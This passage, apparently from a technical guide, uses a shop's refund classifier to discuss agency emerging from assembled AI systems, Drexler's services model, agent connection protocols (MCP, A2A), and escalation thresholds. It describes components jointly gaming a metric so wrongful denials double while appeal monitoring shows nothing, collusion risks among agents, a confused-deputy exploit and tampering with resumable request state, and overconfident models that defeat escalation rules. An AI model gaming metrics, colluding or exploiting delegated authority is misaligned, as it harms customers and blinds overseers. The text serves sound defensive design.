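The classifier has no access to the target, the job only compares estimates with the target, and the target is a number that does nothing by itself. But the assembled system adapts when the consequences of approvals change. If the shop began to pay refunds in two instalments and its records counted each instalment as a refund, 400 approvals would count as 800, and the job would switch to a classifier that approves about 200. If staff took over all payments, every candidate would lead to the same number of refunds, and the comparison would not favour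 a strict one.

A simpler job might tighten the classifier by a fixed amount whenever the count exceeds 400. If staff took over and paid 600 refunds a day, this job would keep tightening the classifier every night to no effect, so the system would fail the strict test, as the thermostat does. But honest customers would be affected in much the same way during the strike, so the shop needs to examine the whole system with either job. Engineers have long studied such systems in control theory, which Inria (2026), a French computer science institute, counts among the foundations of agentic AI.

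Miehling and colleagues argue more broadly that a system can have a collective kind of agency because of feedback between agents and people, between agents and their environment, and among the agents themselves, so developers who look only at individual models will underestimate both what the system can do and its risks. Their position paper draws these mechanisms from other fields, and the systems it discusses are built from language models with tools, which already have some agency. The refund system is simpler, but it shows agency at the system level more clearly because its parts have almost no agency of their own.

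### Drexler's case for services

Simple parts can form an agent, but Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a system need not become one, even if it is far more capable than people. In his model, called Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence belongs to a large collection of services, including one that develops new services. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes each service as delivering bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's examples. The model includes agents, but Drexler described them in his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) as useful products, not as central.

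Drexler argues that learning and acting can be separate. For example, a development process can produce a better translator without the translator changing itself or wanting to improve. He also argues that strong optimisation can keep a system narrow. If the system's objective covers one task and penalises resource use and side effects, pursuing long-term plans wastes resources.

An agent whose choices meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern consistency conditions acts as if it maximised a single utility function. Drexler points out that a system made of such agents need not do so. Suppose three components vote on each claim. The first prefers a refund, then a voucher, then denial. The second prefers the voucher, then denial, then the refund. The third prefers denial, then the refund, then the voucher. Each ranking is consistent, but majorities prefer the refund to the voucher, the voucher to denial,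 and denial to the refund, so no single ranking of outcomes fits the system's votes.

This shows that composition doesn't guarantee a unified goal, but a composed system can still have one. In the refund system, the nightly job set a common target without any voting.

Drexler later developed the idea into *open agencies*, in which separate systems propose plans, criticise them and carry them out, while people choose among the proposals. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his review of the 2019 report, he prefers such agencies to single powerful agents, which he considers riskier and harder to build than an equally capable agency. To make it difficult for the parts to collude, he suggests giving them different knowledge and roles, making proposers compete, and having critics keep no memory of earlier rounds. For refunds, one component could propose an answer, another could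 check it for mistakes, and a supervisor could decide the expensive cases.

### The pressure on tools to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only inform people will lose out to systems that act. One reason is staff time. If staff spend three minutes confirming each of the shop's 1,000 daily answers, they spend 50 hours a day on work that a competitor avoids by letting the component pay customers directly. The other reason is that a system can reason better when it chooses which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside sources to consult. For example, a component that can decide to fetch the courier's record has an advantage over one that only receives four fields.

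Drexler's report answers the argument from cost by arguing that competition gives people little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI systems, and that a unified agent offers no compelling value beyond what services already provide. In the shop, competition might favour a component that chooses which photograph to request, but not one that decides how generous the shop should be. This answer seems good for a shop with clear goals, but it is weaker for someone who wants a system to make money by any available means with hardly any supervision, because bounded services don't provide that.

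Drexler says in his review that he still knows of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents are more valuable or safer. But he concedes that language models may make general agentic systems easier to reach than he had thought, and that people will probably develop them anyway, partly because of inertia and bragging rights. If so, showing that an agent isn't needed won't be enough to stop people from building one.

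Richard Ngo discussed the services model with Drexler over several months. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he considered the ideas important but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions. Drexler had commented on early drafts of Ngo's summary, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, although Ngo warned that he had likely still misrepresented Drexler in places.

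Gwern's argument is strongest against systems that only give answers. It is weaker against Drexler's services because those can include agents that act within a narrow task.

### A goal that nobody assigned

In the refund system, someone typed in the number 400, but an assembled system can also move towards an outcome that nobody wrote down. Suppose the shop trains its classifier to save money and penalises it for appeals. A separate component writes the refusal letters and is also trained to reduce appeals. At first the classifier wrongly denies 50 customers a day, and 40 percent of them, or 20, appeal. The letter writer then learns wording that lowers the rate to 20 percent, or 10 appeals a day. Each denial now brings the classifier a smaller penalty on average, so its training pushes wrongful denials up to 100 a day, which brings appeals back to 20.

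The team that watches appeals sees no change, and a reviewer might find every letter polite. But together, the two components have doubled the number of honest customers who get nothing.

Drexler doesn't rule out agent-like behaviour emerging from a system whose parts aren't agents. In his 2019 report, he says the conditions for avoiding it need further study. He also expects systems of services to drift towards goals that are useful for many purposes, such as gaining resources. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, a word for movements like a plant's growth towards light, and holds that a system with tropisms is not equivalent to an agent with a will.

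The distinction matters little to a customer who was wrongly refused, but it affects what the shop should expect when it intervenes. If the shop bans the discouraging wording, a system that plans might immediately try another way of reducing appeals, such as asking for more documents. A system with only a tropism won't switch to another method until training happens to favour one. Frequent retraining shortens that delay, so the shop can't rely on the difference for long.

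### Taking an agent apart on purpose

Some AI safety researchers who build on Drexler's work propose deliberately separating an agent's goals, knowledge of the situation, ability to plan and ability to act, with some structure to pass information among them. People already divide these functions among themselves. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies the knowledge, plans and actions but takes the goals from the patient's wishes. A management consultant may supply knowledge and plans for the client's goals.

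In a system that handles refunds, managers could write the goal, order and courier records could supply the knowledge, a language model could suggest the next step, and the payment system could carry it out. The main advantage is that the language model might give useful advice without having goals of its own, just as a homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle anyone. Managers can read and change the written goal, include instructions about when to ask them again, and reject a plan before the payment system acts on it.

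This arrangement also has drawbacks. Which facts matter depends on the goal, so a part that gathers facts without access to the goal may collect the wrong ones. Parts that were developed together will probably work better than parts from different sources, and passing everything between them as free text may be inefficient. It might also be hard to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it goals, or its developers might have given it some deliberately. Its plans could then serve those goals in addition to the shop's.

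The proposal is exploratory, with no strong claim that such systems would be easy to build or safe. Even if the planner has no goals, connecting all four functions produces a system that pursues a goal. The shop gains places to inspect and interrupt that system, but loses them if the payment system carries out every plan automatically.

### Does the number of agents matter?

Some European texts seem to define an agentic system as one with several parts. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) object to two of these texts, arguing that a system is agentic when it perceives, reasons and acts in a loop and has access to tools. On this view, a single language model that can change a live database is highly agentic, while several models that only exchange messages may have little effect on anything.

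One of their targets is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions. The criticism has a basis, since the EDPS's *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) says that agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents" and that most practical applications don't qualify because they are individual agents. But the same chapter opens by defining agentic AI through autonomy, planning and goals, and it describes single AI agents as acting autonomously with tools. It also seems to exclude current applications partly because they have human oversight and run in controlled settings. The chapter is therefore inconsistent about whether agentic AI requires multiple agents, and the report is a forecast of technology trends, not a law.

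The other target is a report on the European agentic AI landscape, from which Osmond and Jego quote the phrase "a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a specific subtask", a definition based on the number of agents. They attribute the report to the European Commission, but the Commission's notice about it, *Agentic AI* (2026), names the StepUp StartUps consortium as the publisher. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites both texts for a different description, of AI agents as systems that carry out sequences of actions across tools and data sources to achieve goals.

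Other official texts don't rely on the number of agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says only that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for configurations of several agents, and that the relation between "AI agent" and "agentic AI" is still evolving. The Commission's funding call *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors* describes a large model as the "brain" of an agent that plans and uses tools. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines an AI agent as a system that uses language models to meet a goal.

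Osmond and Jego worry that a definition based on the number of agents would create a safe harbour for single agents. This hasn't happened under the AI Act. The Commission states that the Act has no separate category for AI agents and that its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models already apply to agents.

Osmond and Jego are right that the number of agents is a poor test of agency. But their emphasis on loops and tools could lead the shop to overlook its refund system, which contains no language model and runs its loop only once a night. Having several agents can still add risks. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies that need evaluation.

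### Services and general models in 2025 and 2026

Many current systems run a general language model in a harness and let it call *subagents*, further runs of a model with their own instructions and a narrower task. This resembles Drexler's picture in several ways. The systems divide work into roles. In OpenAI's guide, for example, a main model can call a refund agent as a tool. Developers train the model beforehand, so it can work without learning during the task. Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 firms tended to limit customer-facing agents to narrow work, and the EDPS had predicted a move towards specialised agents.

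Drexler admits that he expected the parts to be specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He replies that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many focused roles. Many products fit this description. He also accepts that the models' general ability significantly weakens his earlier argument that putting broad abilities into a single system would be too complex.

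Using one general model for every role also makes the separation less secure. To guard against collusion, Drexler calls for parts with different knowledge and critics without memory. If the shop runs the same model as proposer and critic and gives both a shared notes file, the two roles lack the conditions that were supposed to make them independent. Drexler calls lasting memory and communication between models "strictly optional", but the EDPS treats lasting memory as a normal feature of agentic AI.

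The evidence therefore supports Drexler on how people assemble capable systems and Gwern on the direction of change, since developers keep adding tools and choices at runtime. It gives less support to the idea that these systems will remain bounded. The same harness can run a narrow task or an open-ended one, and switching between them may take only a new instruction. In November 2025 the EDPS wrote that nobody had yet built agentic systems that could run complex business processes independently, but that judgement may already be too cautious.

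### Signs that the whole needs its own assessment

Shared memory is a reason to examine the whole system as well as its parts. If the refund component writes "customer often reports damage" and the letter writer later treats this as evidence of dishonesty, the two components have together produced a suspicion that neither produced alone. The shop can check for this by running the same cases with the shared notes intact, then empty, then in a different order. A read-only table of postage rates is much less worrying, because no component can use it to influence another.

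A feedback loop can also run through the environment, which a diagram of the software won't show. Strict refusals may drive honest customers away while persistent fraudsters stay, which raises the share of false claims and makes strictness look justified in the next round of training. To find such loops, the shop should trace each answer to the people it affects and check whether their reactions return as inputs or training data. It could also have staff decide a small random sample of claims, to get some outcomes that the component's answers didn't shape.

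Components that share an optimisation target should be tested together, even if they never communicate. The shop can list the measures used to train, select or reward each component and look for any that apply to more than one. It could then retrain either the classifier or the letter writer while holding the other fixed, retrain both together, and count wrongful denials as well as appeals in each case. If retraining both causes much more harm than retraining one, separate tests would have missed most of that harm.

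None of these signs proves that the whole system is an agent, but the shop can test this by disturbing a copy of it. It might run the copy for a few simulated weeks with 50% more claims and the same share of honest ones. If refunds also rise by 50%, they are tracking the number of claims. If they return to 400, the shop should change the target to 350 and see whether refunds fall to match. It should then limit how strict the classifier may become. If refunds still fall to 350, perhaps because more claims end up in a queue that staff can't clear, the system is reaching the target in a way that testing the classifier alone would not have revealed.

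## Connecting the component: tool call, agent as tool, or handoff

A refund classifier affects nobody until the shop connects it to something that acts on its answers. The same classifier could occupy several positions:

- *Worker.* The orchestrator sends it a claim and gets back "approve", "deny" or "escalate".
- *Gate.* The investigating version settles the claim, but the payment system pays only if the classifier approves too.
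- *Router.* It decides which part handles the claim next, for example by sending cheap claims to a fixed procedure and claims with photographs to a language model.
- *Monitor.* It reviews the day's refunds overnight and flags odd ones for staff.
- *Orchestrator.* It directs the other components itself.

The effect of a mistake depends on the component's position. A gate that raises a false alarm blocks an honest customer even if the worker got the case right, while a monitor that raises one only wastes some staff time. Routers and orchestrators are easy to confuse because both direct work. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes a router as typically a single classification step that keeps no record of the conversation. An orchestrator keeps that record and continues directing work over many turns.

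### A small model in charge of more capable ones

An orchestrator can be less capable than the models it directs. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to direct models that included OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.

They started from an existing model, Qwen3-8B. On each turn it reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, for up to 50 turns. Its tools include web search, a program that runs code, specialised models for mathematics and coding, and general models. Each tool has the same kind of interface, with a name, a description and a list of parameters. To write the description for a model, the researchers had it attempt ten training tasks, then had another model write up its strengths and weaknesses.

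The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning. Failed attempts received no reward, while successful ones received a weighted sum of scores for correctness, low cost, speed and use of the user's preferred tools. A cheap wrong answer could therefore never receive a higher reward than an expensive right one. The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices to keep the model from relying on a fixed set.

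The evaluation used three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has difficult academic questions; FRAMES, which has questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, which has conversations with simulated customers. Scores are percentages, and cost and time are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Time (minutes) |
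|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5, prompted to orchestrate | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to orchestrate | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Trained 8B orchestrator | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

The last two rows are probably the most informative because they compare the same model, with the same tools, before and after training. Training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost to a third. The trained model leads GPT-5 with basic tools by only 2 to 2.5 points, and OpenAI had reported 84.2 for GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, which Su and colleagues couldn't reproduce. So the evidence that a small orchestrator can beat a strong model is weaker than the evidence that it can match one at about 30 percent of the cost. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may orchestrate better without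 special training.

GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models, mostly because it kept calling the weaker GPT-5-mini. In a pilot study on 300 HLE problems, the researchers asked the models for the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini in 98 percent of cases, and Qwen3-8B passed the work to GPT-5 in 73 percent. A shop that only tells a general model to use the cheapest suitable component should therefore count how often the model calls each one.

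The trained orchestrator also did better than the alternatives with models that weren't used in its training. It needed little data. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* reports 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts. But the method depends on outcomes that a program can check. In the synthetic tasks, the program could compare the final database with a correct one. The shop could use the same kind of check to confirm that the right order received the right refund, but it often won't know for weeks, if ever, whether the customer's claim was honest.

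In this experiment GPT-5 was a tool, although it was far more capable than its caller. The word describes how one part uses another.

### What a tool can return

*Agents are not tools*, a post on a Google developer forum, distinguishes agents from tools by what the caller can get back. A tool call is always in progress, complete or in error, and the caller gets an error whenever the input or the result falls outside the tool's defined set. A slow action can still be a tool call, since the tool may return a reference that the caller uses to check on the action later. After an error, the caller starts a new action rather than resuming the old one.

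An agent can also return an unfinished task and ask for more information. In the post's example, an agent asked to change a customer's address might reply that it first needs proof of the new address, or that the account needs a phone number too. It may already have done part of the work. The caller can then supply what is missing, ask a person or give up, so the task may never finish.

The post calls the tool interface a "degenerative case" of the agent interface, meaning an agent interface without the possibility of interruption. A currency converter can sit behind an agent interface and never interrupt the caller, but an agent behind a strict tool interface has no proper way to ask a question. The post recommends putting an agent behind a tool interface only when the caller never needs anything except a completed action or an error.

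The post argues for keeping the more limited interface so that the code around tools stays predictable. It compares an agent's interruption to GOTO, an old programming instruction that jumps to another part of a program and may never come back. Programmers found code with many such jumps hard to follow and learned to confine them to a few places. The post proposes similarly confining interruptions to the boundaries between agents.

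This rule is useful for designing interfaces, but it doesn't show whether a component has a goal. The frozen version would still fail all five earlier tests of agency if the shop put it behind an agent interface, and the investigating version chooses its own steps even when another program calls it as a tool.

### A tool to one caller and an agent to another

In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, Jones and Blount (2026) say that the boundary "depends on the interaction rather than the code behind the endpoint" (the address at which a program receives requests). They add that one system may offer both kinds of interface.

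Suppose the investigating version has two callers. Every night, an audit program sends it closed cases with complete records to check whether it would have approved them. The audit program always gets an answer or an error, so for that program the component is a tool. During the day, the orchestrator sends incomplete live claims, and the component sometimes replies with a question. For the orchestrator, the component is an agent in the interface sense, though both callers call the same code.

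OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses another criterion, who owns the final answer to the user. Specialists are agents used as tools when a manager calls them for bounded tasks and stays responsible for the reply. In a handoff, a specialist takes over the conversation for its part of the work.

The two criteria are independent, so the shop has to decide separately whether the component may return unfinished work and who replies to the customer. For example, a component may return questions while the orchestrator still writes everything the customer reads.

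### What MCP and A2A carry

Two open protocols now cover many of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to servers that offer tools, data and prompts, and the application controls the connection. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects independent agents that may belong to different companies.

An A2A exchange usually starts with an Agent Card, a published description of the agent's skills, addresses, protocol versions and security requirements. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes a skill as something the agent "is likely to succeed at", so the card is the supplier's claim and doesn't replace testing the agent. The client then sends a message. A simple request may get a direct reply, while longer work becomes a task with its own identifier, and the agent can report progress on it and deliver documents or other outputs. The client doesn't see which tools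 the remote agent uses or how it reasons.

The states of an A2A task are the clearest difference from a traditional tool call. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists most of them, and the Agentic AI Foundation includes the one for missing authorisation in version 1.0. For refunds, they might work like this:

| State | When a refund task would be in it |
|---|---|
| Submitted or working | The component has the claim and is checking it |
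| Input required | The customer hasn't supplied proof of purchase |
| Authorisation required | The component needs permission to read the customer's account at a marketplace |
| Completed | The component has reached a decision, including a decision to deny |
| Failed | The order database is down |
| Cancelled | The customer has withdrawn the claim |
| Rejected | The claim is for another shop's product, so the component won't take it |

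A denial belongs under "completed" because the component has decided the claim. If developers record it as "failed", an orchestrator that retries failed tasks will keep resubmitting the claim, and the component may eventually approve it.

The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* (2025) recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. This is still a reasonable default, but MCP has since changed. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, part of the 28 July 2026 version, a tool call can return a request for more input. The application collects the answer and repeats the original request with the answer attached, along with a string in which the server stored whatever it needs to continue. In earlier versions, a server could request input only while the original call stayed open.

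So an MCP tool can now do more than complete or fail. The Model Context Protocol's (2026) announcement of the new version also describes an extension that lets a server answer a call with a handle for a long-running task. MCP and A2A still differ, mainly in how open the exchange is. An MCP server asks for specific items and gets the same request again, whereas an A2A agent can suggest a substitute, negotiate the scope of the work and keep the task on its own side throughout.

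### One refund request without proof of purchase

A customer writes that a $24 mug arrived chipped. It was a gift, so she has no order number, and the shop's rules require proof of purchase. The next step depends on how the shop has connected the refund component.

**Tool call.** The frozen version needs the price and the number of days since delivery, which the orchestrator can't look up without an order. If the orchestrator calls the classifier anyway, it gets an error. It then has to work out what is missing, ask the customer, find the order and make a new call. The classifier has no record of the earlier attempt. With the newer MCP pattern, the developers could have the refund tool return a request for the order number, but the orchestrator would still have to ask the customer.

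**Agent as tool.** The orchestrator sends the investigating version a short text about the chipped mug. According to Microsoft, an agent called as a tool gets only what is in the call, and its caller sees only the final text. If the customer uploaded a bank statement earlier and the orchestrator leaves it out of the call, the component will ask for proof that the shop already has.

Suppose the component searches by name and address, finds two possible orders and replies that it needs a receipt. By default in LangChain, it starts afresh on the next call, so it must repeat the search unless its reply included the two order numbers and the orchestrator passes them back. Developers can avoid repeating the search by pausing the component to collect the customer's answer, then resuming it.

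In a **handoff**, the orchestrator transfers the conversation to the investigating version, which asks for a receipt, reads it, decides and writes to the customer itself. This avoids losing information between the two parts, as long as the earlier messages are transferred too. But if the customer then asks about another parcel, the component has to pass the conversation back or answer a question outside its job.

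| Connection | Who holds the state | Who may ask the customer | Who answers for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The orchestrator | The orchestrator | The orchestrator's team |
| Agent as tool | The orchestrator, apart from the component's own steps during a call | The orchestrator, unless the component can pause to ask | The orchestrator's team |
| Handoff | The refund component | The refund component | The refund component's team |

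In the first two rows, the refund team is still responsible for the accuracy of the component's decision. The customer can hold the shop responsible in every case, so the last column shows only who inside the shop must explain and correct a bad reply.

An A2A task falls between these patterns. The remote agent keeps the state but sends its question to the client, and the orchestrator can keep talking to the customer. This would suit a shop whose refund component belongs to an outside supplier.

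Where to keep the state matters more when a case has to wait. If the customer needs five days to get the receipt from whoever bought the mug, some part of the system has to keep the case open that long. The string that an MCP server sends out is a poor place to store the case, because the string should expire quickly. The shop could instead store the case in its own database and have the tool return a case number, which the orchestrator passes back in later calls.

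### What the component can do and what it may do

None of these connections determines whether the component is allowed to make payments. Foster treats authority as a relation between an agent and its principal, the person or organisation for whom it acts. An engineer could therefore learn what a component can do by inspecting every part of it, and still not know whether it is authorised to do it.

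Suppose the refund component holds a key that can refund any order, but managers allow it to refund only up to 100 dollars, and only with proof of purchase. It also acts for two principals, the customer and the shop. The customer is entitled to make a claim about her own order, and the shop decides whether to spend its money, so a proper refund needs authority from both.

A *confused deputy* is a program that ends up using its authority for a caller that lacks it. For example, a customer might give the orchestrator the number of someone else's order and ask for the refund on a new card. The orchestrator can't pay anyone, so its developers may not have worried about this. The orchestrator passes the request to the refund component, which finds a valid order and a plausible complaint. The payment system then accepts the component's key and sends the customer money that he could not have obtained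 himself.

To prevent this, each request should carry the verified identity of the customer it is for, and the payment system should check both that this customer owns the order and that the component is allowed to pay. Checking the caller's identity isn't enough. The A2A Project requires a server to authenticate every incoming request, but the orchestrator in this example would pass that check because it really is the shop's orchestrator.

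The same problem can arise when an unfinished call resumes. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a server that stores its progress in an unprotected string and returns it to the client. A dishonest client can edit the string to skip the confirmation step and substitute another target. In the shop, the client could change "waiting for proof, 24 dollars" to "proof accepted, 240 dollars".

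MCP therefore requires servers to protect the string against tampering if it affects authorisation or business decisions. Servers should also tie it to the authenticated user and the original request, and make it expire quickly. Even then, a client could send the same valid string twice, so the shop still needs the payment system's check against duplicate refunds.

Similarly, a handoff that passes on the conversation shouldn't also pass on the orchestrator's permissions. A customer's claim that a supervisor has already approved the refund is not an approval. Giving each component only the permissions it needs also limits the damage from other faults.

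### Signs of a wrong connection

**Questions arrive as error codes.** *Agents are not tools* warns that developers may try to fit requests for information into error handling. The shop can search its logs for errors followed by another call about the same claim with one more field filled in. If 90 of a day's 120 errors follow this pattern, most of the errors are requests for information, and the component needs an interface that lets it ask questions. The orchestrator may be treating these requests as faults and retrying without asking the customer.

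**The task loses its state.** Customers have to send the same photograph twice, or the component repeats a lookup it made a minute earlier. LangChain notes that subagents often do the work but leave the results out of their final message, which is all the orchestrator receives. Telling the component exactly what to return may be enough. If cases regularly take several rounds, a lasting task or a handoff is probably better. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) compared 70 public agent projects and found that deeper coordination tended to go with more explicit arrangements for keeping context. The comparison can't show that one causes the other, but it is consistent with the idea that dividing work creates a need to pass information between the parts.

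Two components can send the customer conflicting replies. For example, the refund component rejects a claim, and a moment later the orchestrator sends an apology and promises a voucher. Each message may be reasonable by itself, but nobody decided which component should reply. The shop should choose one component to reply in each branch of the conversation and block the other from messaging the customer.

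**The component keeps requesting more input.** MCP doesn't limit how many times a server may do this. Körbächer advises counting the rounds and stopping at a set limit. A claim that reaches the limit should probably go to a member of staff, since a customer who has answered five questions deserves more than an automatic refusal.

**Splitting an agent can add approvals without improving results.** OpenAI advises starting with one agent because splitting too early creates more prompts, records to read and points that need approval. Suppose the shop divides the investigating version into one agent that gathers evidence and another that decides, and staff must approve an extra step in 200 cases a day. At two minutes each, the approvals take 6 hours and 40 minutes of staff time a day. The shop can test the split by running the same cases through both versions. If the divided version doesn't make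 fewer mistakes, and its two agents don't need different tools, permissions or instructions, the shop should merge them.

The opposite mistake is to wrap a simple component in an unnecessary agent. If the shop puts a language model in front of the frozen classifier, the payment system may receive a paragraph instead of one of three words. Every call also becomes slower, and the model's output may not match the classifier's decision.

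## Deciding when the component should escalate

No matter how the shop connects its refund component, some claims will be too uncertain for the component to settle. It can escalate these to a person or a more capable model. But every escalation takes time or money, and the recipient can be wrong too, so the shop has to decide which claims are worth escalating.

### A threshold from three numbers

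The basic rule compares the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from escalating. Engineers call it the reject option and credit it to C. K. Chow, who studied when a character-recognition machine should decline to classify a symbol.

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs the shop 100 dollars on average, a review costs 8 dollars of staff time, and reviewers err in 2 percent of cases. If the component's probability of error on a claim is e, then

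cost of acting = 100e

cost of escalating = 8 + 0.02 × 100 = 10

The shop should therefore escalate when e is above 0.10. In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, plus the reviewer's error rate.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who never errs, and proves that its threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost when the component's probabilities are accurate. With the shop's numbers, the formula gives a threshold of 0.08. Accounting for the reviewer's mistakes raises it to 0.10.

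Suppose 700 of the shop's 1,000 daily claims have an error probability of 0.02, 200 have 0.08, and 100 have 0.30. The table gives the expected daily cost in dollars.

| Claims escalated | Reviewers err in 2% of cases | Reviewers err in 6% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| The 100 most uncertain | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| The 300 most uncertain | 4,400 | 5,600 |
| All 1,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |

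With accurate reviewers, escalating the worst 100 claims saves 2,000 dollars a day. Escalating the next 200 too cuts those savings by 400 dollars, because each review costs 10 dollars but prevents only 8 dollars in expected mistakes.

The threshold also depends on the cost of a wrong decision. If that cost is the price of the item, the threshold is about 0.02 for a 2,000-dollar laptop and 0.69 for a 12-dollar mug, so staff should review almost any doubtful laptop claim but hardly any mug claims.

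### Overloaded reviewers and false confidence

At five minutes a claim, 100 reviews take a little over 8 hours of staff time, and 300 take 25 hours. If the same staff rush through the longer queue and their error rate rises from 2 to 6 percent, escalating 300 claims costs 5,600 dollars a day instead of 4,400. Some of the extra cost comes from the 100 hardest claims, which staff review less accurately because they also have 200 easier ones to get through. The threshold should therefore be higher on busy days, rising to 0.14 when the error rate is 6 percent.

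False confidence can be more expensive. Suppose the component reports an error probability of 0.02 for the 100 hardest claims. None reaches the threshold, so the shop pays 6,000 dollars a day, as it would with no escalation. The reported probabilities imply a cost of only 3,200 dollars, which is less than the lowest cost the shop could achieve. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the component reports the same error probability for the hard claims as for the 700 easy ones.

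A random audit can reveal the problem. If staff check 40 of the 800 supposedly safe claims each day, they should find about 66 mistakes in a month, whereas the reported probabilities imply 24. The audit costs 320 dollars a day.

Probabilities can also be accurate on average but useless. A component is *calibrated* if, for example, 8 percent of the claims to which it gives an error probability of 0.08 turn out wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant estimate can be calibrated. The shop's component makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 claims, so if it reported 0.06 every time, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never escalate a claim.

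Language models often estimate their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and found overconfidence in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average. It estimated its accuracy at 80 percent, and the actual figure was 78 percent. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of online comments.

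In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. An escalation rule based on confidence alone changed none of the five models' actions. By contrast, when *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) used the raw probability of the chosen action as a confidence score, nearly every run looked uncertain, including the successful ones.

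*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that stated confidence is still useful for ranking, but that developers must recalibrate it before treating it as a probability. The shop could therefore use it to decide which claims staff see first, and set the escalation threshold from its own records of mistakes.

### What learning to defer adds

The threshold of 0.10 assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of claim. *Learning to defer* (Madras and colleagues, 2018; Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) drops this assumption. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as including the expert's accuracy in the objective used to train the deferral rule. With the shop's costs, the component should escalate a claim when its own error probability on that claim exceeds the reviewer's by more than 0.08.

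Suppose that 50 of the 100 hardest claims involve contradictory delivery records. Staff can phone the courier, so they err in only 2 percent of these. The other 50 depend on whether a mug was already chipped when it left the warehouse, which nobody can tell. Staff err in 30 percent of those, the same rate as the component. Escalating all 100 claims costs 2,400 dollars. Escalating only the delivery disputes costs 2,000, because the shop no longer pays for reviews that don't reduce errors. The component is equally uncertain about both groups, so no threshold on its uncertainty could separate them.

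Training the classifier together with the deferral rule can also focus the classifier on the claims it will keep. But the shop needs records of how its reviewers do on different kinds of claims, and these go out of date. A rule based on experienced reviewers may be wrong for the temporary staff who arrive before Christmas.

### Why predicting failure isn't enough

When a component works in several steps, the shop can also intervene in the middle of a case, for example by warning the component or having a larger model take over. This may rescue a case that was going wrong, but it may also spoil one that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give the net change in the success rate as

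p·r − (1 − p)·d

Intervening changes the success rate by pr − (1 − p)d, where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it disrupts. Suppose r = 0.4 and d = 0.1. The change is 0.12 − 0.07 = +0.05 if p = 0.3, but 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05 if p = 0.1. The intervention breaks even at p = d/(r + d), which is 0.2 in this example, and helps only when p is higher.

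The shop's threshold is a special case of this formula. A reviewer who takes over the decision and is wrong in 2 percent of cases has r = 0.98 and d = 0.02, so the net change is p − 0.02. If each mistake costs 100 dollars, the 8-dollar review is worthwhile when p is above 0.10. An intervention with r = 0.4 and d = 0.1 at the same price would be worthwhile only when p is above 0.36.

To test how much accurate prediction helps, Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic model to predict when an agent would fail. On new tasks, it rated a failing example as more likely to fail than a successful one about 94 percent of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, even the less harmful method cut one agent's success rate from 64 percent to about 38 percent. Nearly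 all of that drop came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded straight away.

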